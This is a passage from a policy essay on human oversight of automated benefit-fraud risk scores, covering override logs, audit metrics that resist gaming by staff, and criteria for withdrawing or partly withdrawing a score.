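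The North American rules bind federal bodies. Canada's directive covers systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid it by having someone sign the decision. Departments must publish the results of an impact assessment. Its questionnaire asks whether staff can override the system and whether the department logs overrides, so the published results show whether a log exists but not what it contains. The American memo counts AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, access to government services. An agency that can't meet the minimum practices has to stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memo does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, so it would not have covered Michigan's system.

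No benefit agency, tax authority or regulator appears to publish override rates regularly. To illustrate why audits should examine reliance on a system, the EDPS cited a 2014 finding that Spanish police followed VioGén in 95% of cases. The public often doesn't even know a system exists. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) found that 70 Dutch government organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public register.

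An agency could publish the number of flags, the number of overrides in each direction, the share of those overrides that were right and the estimated share of accepted flags that were wrong. Keeping these figures secret is harder to justify than keeping the criteria behind a score secret. A fraudster who learns that staff catch 5% of wrong flags still doesn't know how to avoid being flagged.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

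Making overrides easier also makes bad ones easier. An official may pay a claimant because he reminds her of her brother, or stop an unflagged claim because she dislikes the claimant's neighbourhood. The ICO recognises that reviewers can introduce errors that the computer would not have made, and tells organisations to have a way to re-examine and reverse reviewers' decisions, for example if one reviewer makes serious errors. In the audit, 4 of the 20 overrides were mistakes. A much higher share would be a reason to require stronger evidence for an override, or to let only some officials make them. Managers would need to collect results over a long period before judging individual officials, since one who makes two overrides a year may just have been unlucky.

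Setting a target for overrides would be worse than setting no target. Suppose managers in the first office respond to the audit by telling staff to override 20% of flags, ten times the current rate. Staff could meet the target by picking 200 flags at random. About 62 of them would be wrong and 138 right, so the agency would spare 62 honest claimants but pay 138 fraudulent claims.

A target for catching wrong flags also fails, because staff can meet it by overriding every flag. An agency therefore has to look at both the share of wrong flags that staff catch and the share of overrides that are right. In the example, random overriding would raise the first from 5% to 20% but cut the second from 80% to 31%. Staff can't easily manipulate these figures if they don't know which accepted files the re-checkers will draw. Managers might still manipulate them by choosing lenient re-checkers, which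 is a good reason for the regular external audits that the EDPS recommends.

### When to withdraw the score

Even a well-run override process can give an agency an excuse to keep a bad tool, as Green argued about human oversight in general. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing and repairs because they expect staff to catch errors. Respondents to the Dutch consultation shared Green's concern that reviewers can make a system look legitimate and then take the blame for its errors.

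Whether the log helps prevent this depends on who reads it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an official's correction of a single result from systemic oversight, in which someone looks at many results and changes the model or how people use it. If half of the 310 wrong flags came from shared houses, correcting them one by one would waste time, and the agency should instead change how the model treats shared addresses.

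An agency can also withdraw the score only partially. It can raise the threshold so that staff have fewer flags to review and more time for each. It can also stop the computer from recommending refusals but still let it select claims for review, with the score hidden from reviewers. In the audit example, 69% of the flags were right, so the score is probably useful for selection even though staff accept far too many of its wrong flags.

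Some problems call for switching the score off. If it finds little more fraud than random checks, its flags are barely worth reviewing. If officials can't find out why someone was flagged, or can't get the facts to test the suspicion, giving them more authority won't help. Nor will it help if the harm comes before the review, as when a payment stops automatically and the claimant can't pay the rent. The agency would have to remove the automatic stop or the score that triggers it. If staff still miss most wrong flags even with time, information and protection from blame, the agency has little reason to expect further training to succeed.

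An agency should decide in advance which audit results would lead it to act, because by the time a system fails an audit, managers may have budgets and reputations tied to it. It might decide to suspend refusals of flagged claims if a re-check finds that more than 10% of accepted flags were wrong. DLA Piper suggests settling who has authority to pause a system and how quickly they can do it. That person should not be the manager whose savings target depends on the score.

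Some critics would withdraw these scores altogether. *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling inherently discriminatory and objects to using random samples as the ground truth for building risk profiles. Such samples call for caution partly because an official can mistake an honest error for fraud as easily in a random case as in a flagged one.

An agency loses more by giving up a good score than a weak one. In the base-rate example, random checks would find less than a tenth as much fraud as the same number of checks chosen by the score. Rotterdam's model was much weaker, and in the earlier illustration it found only about 50 more violations a year than random selection. A city could reasonably accept that loss to stop sending inspectors to single mothers more often than to other people.
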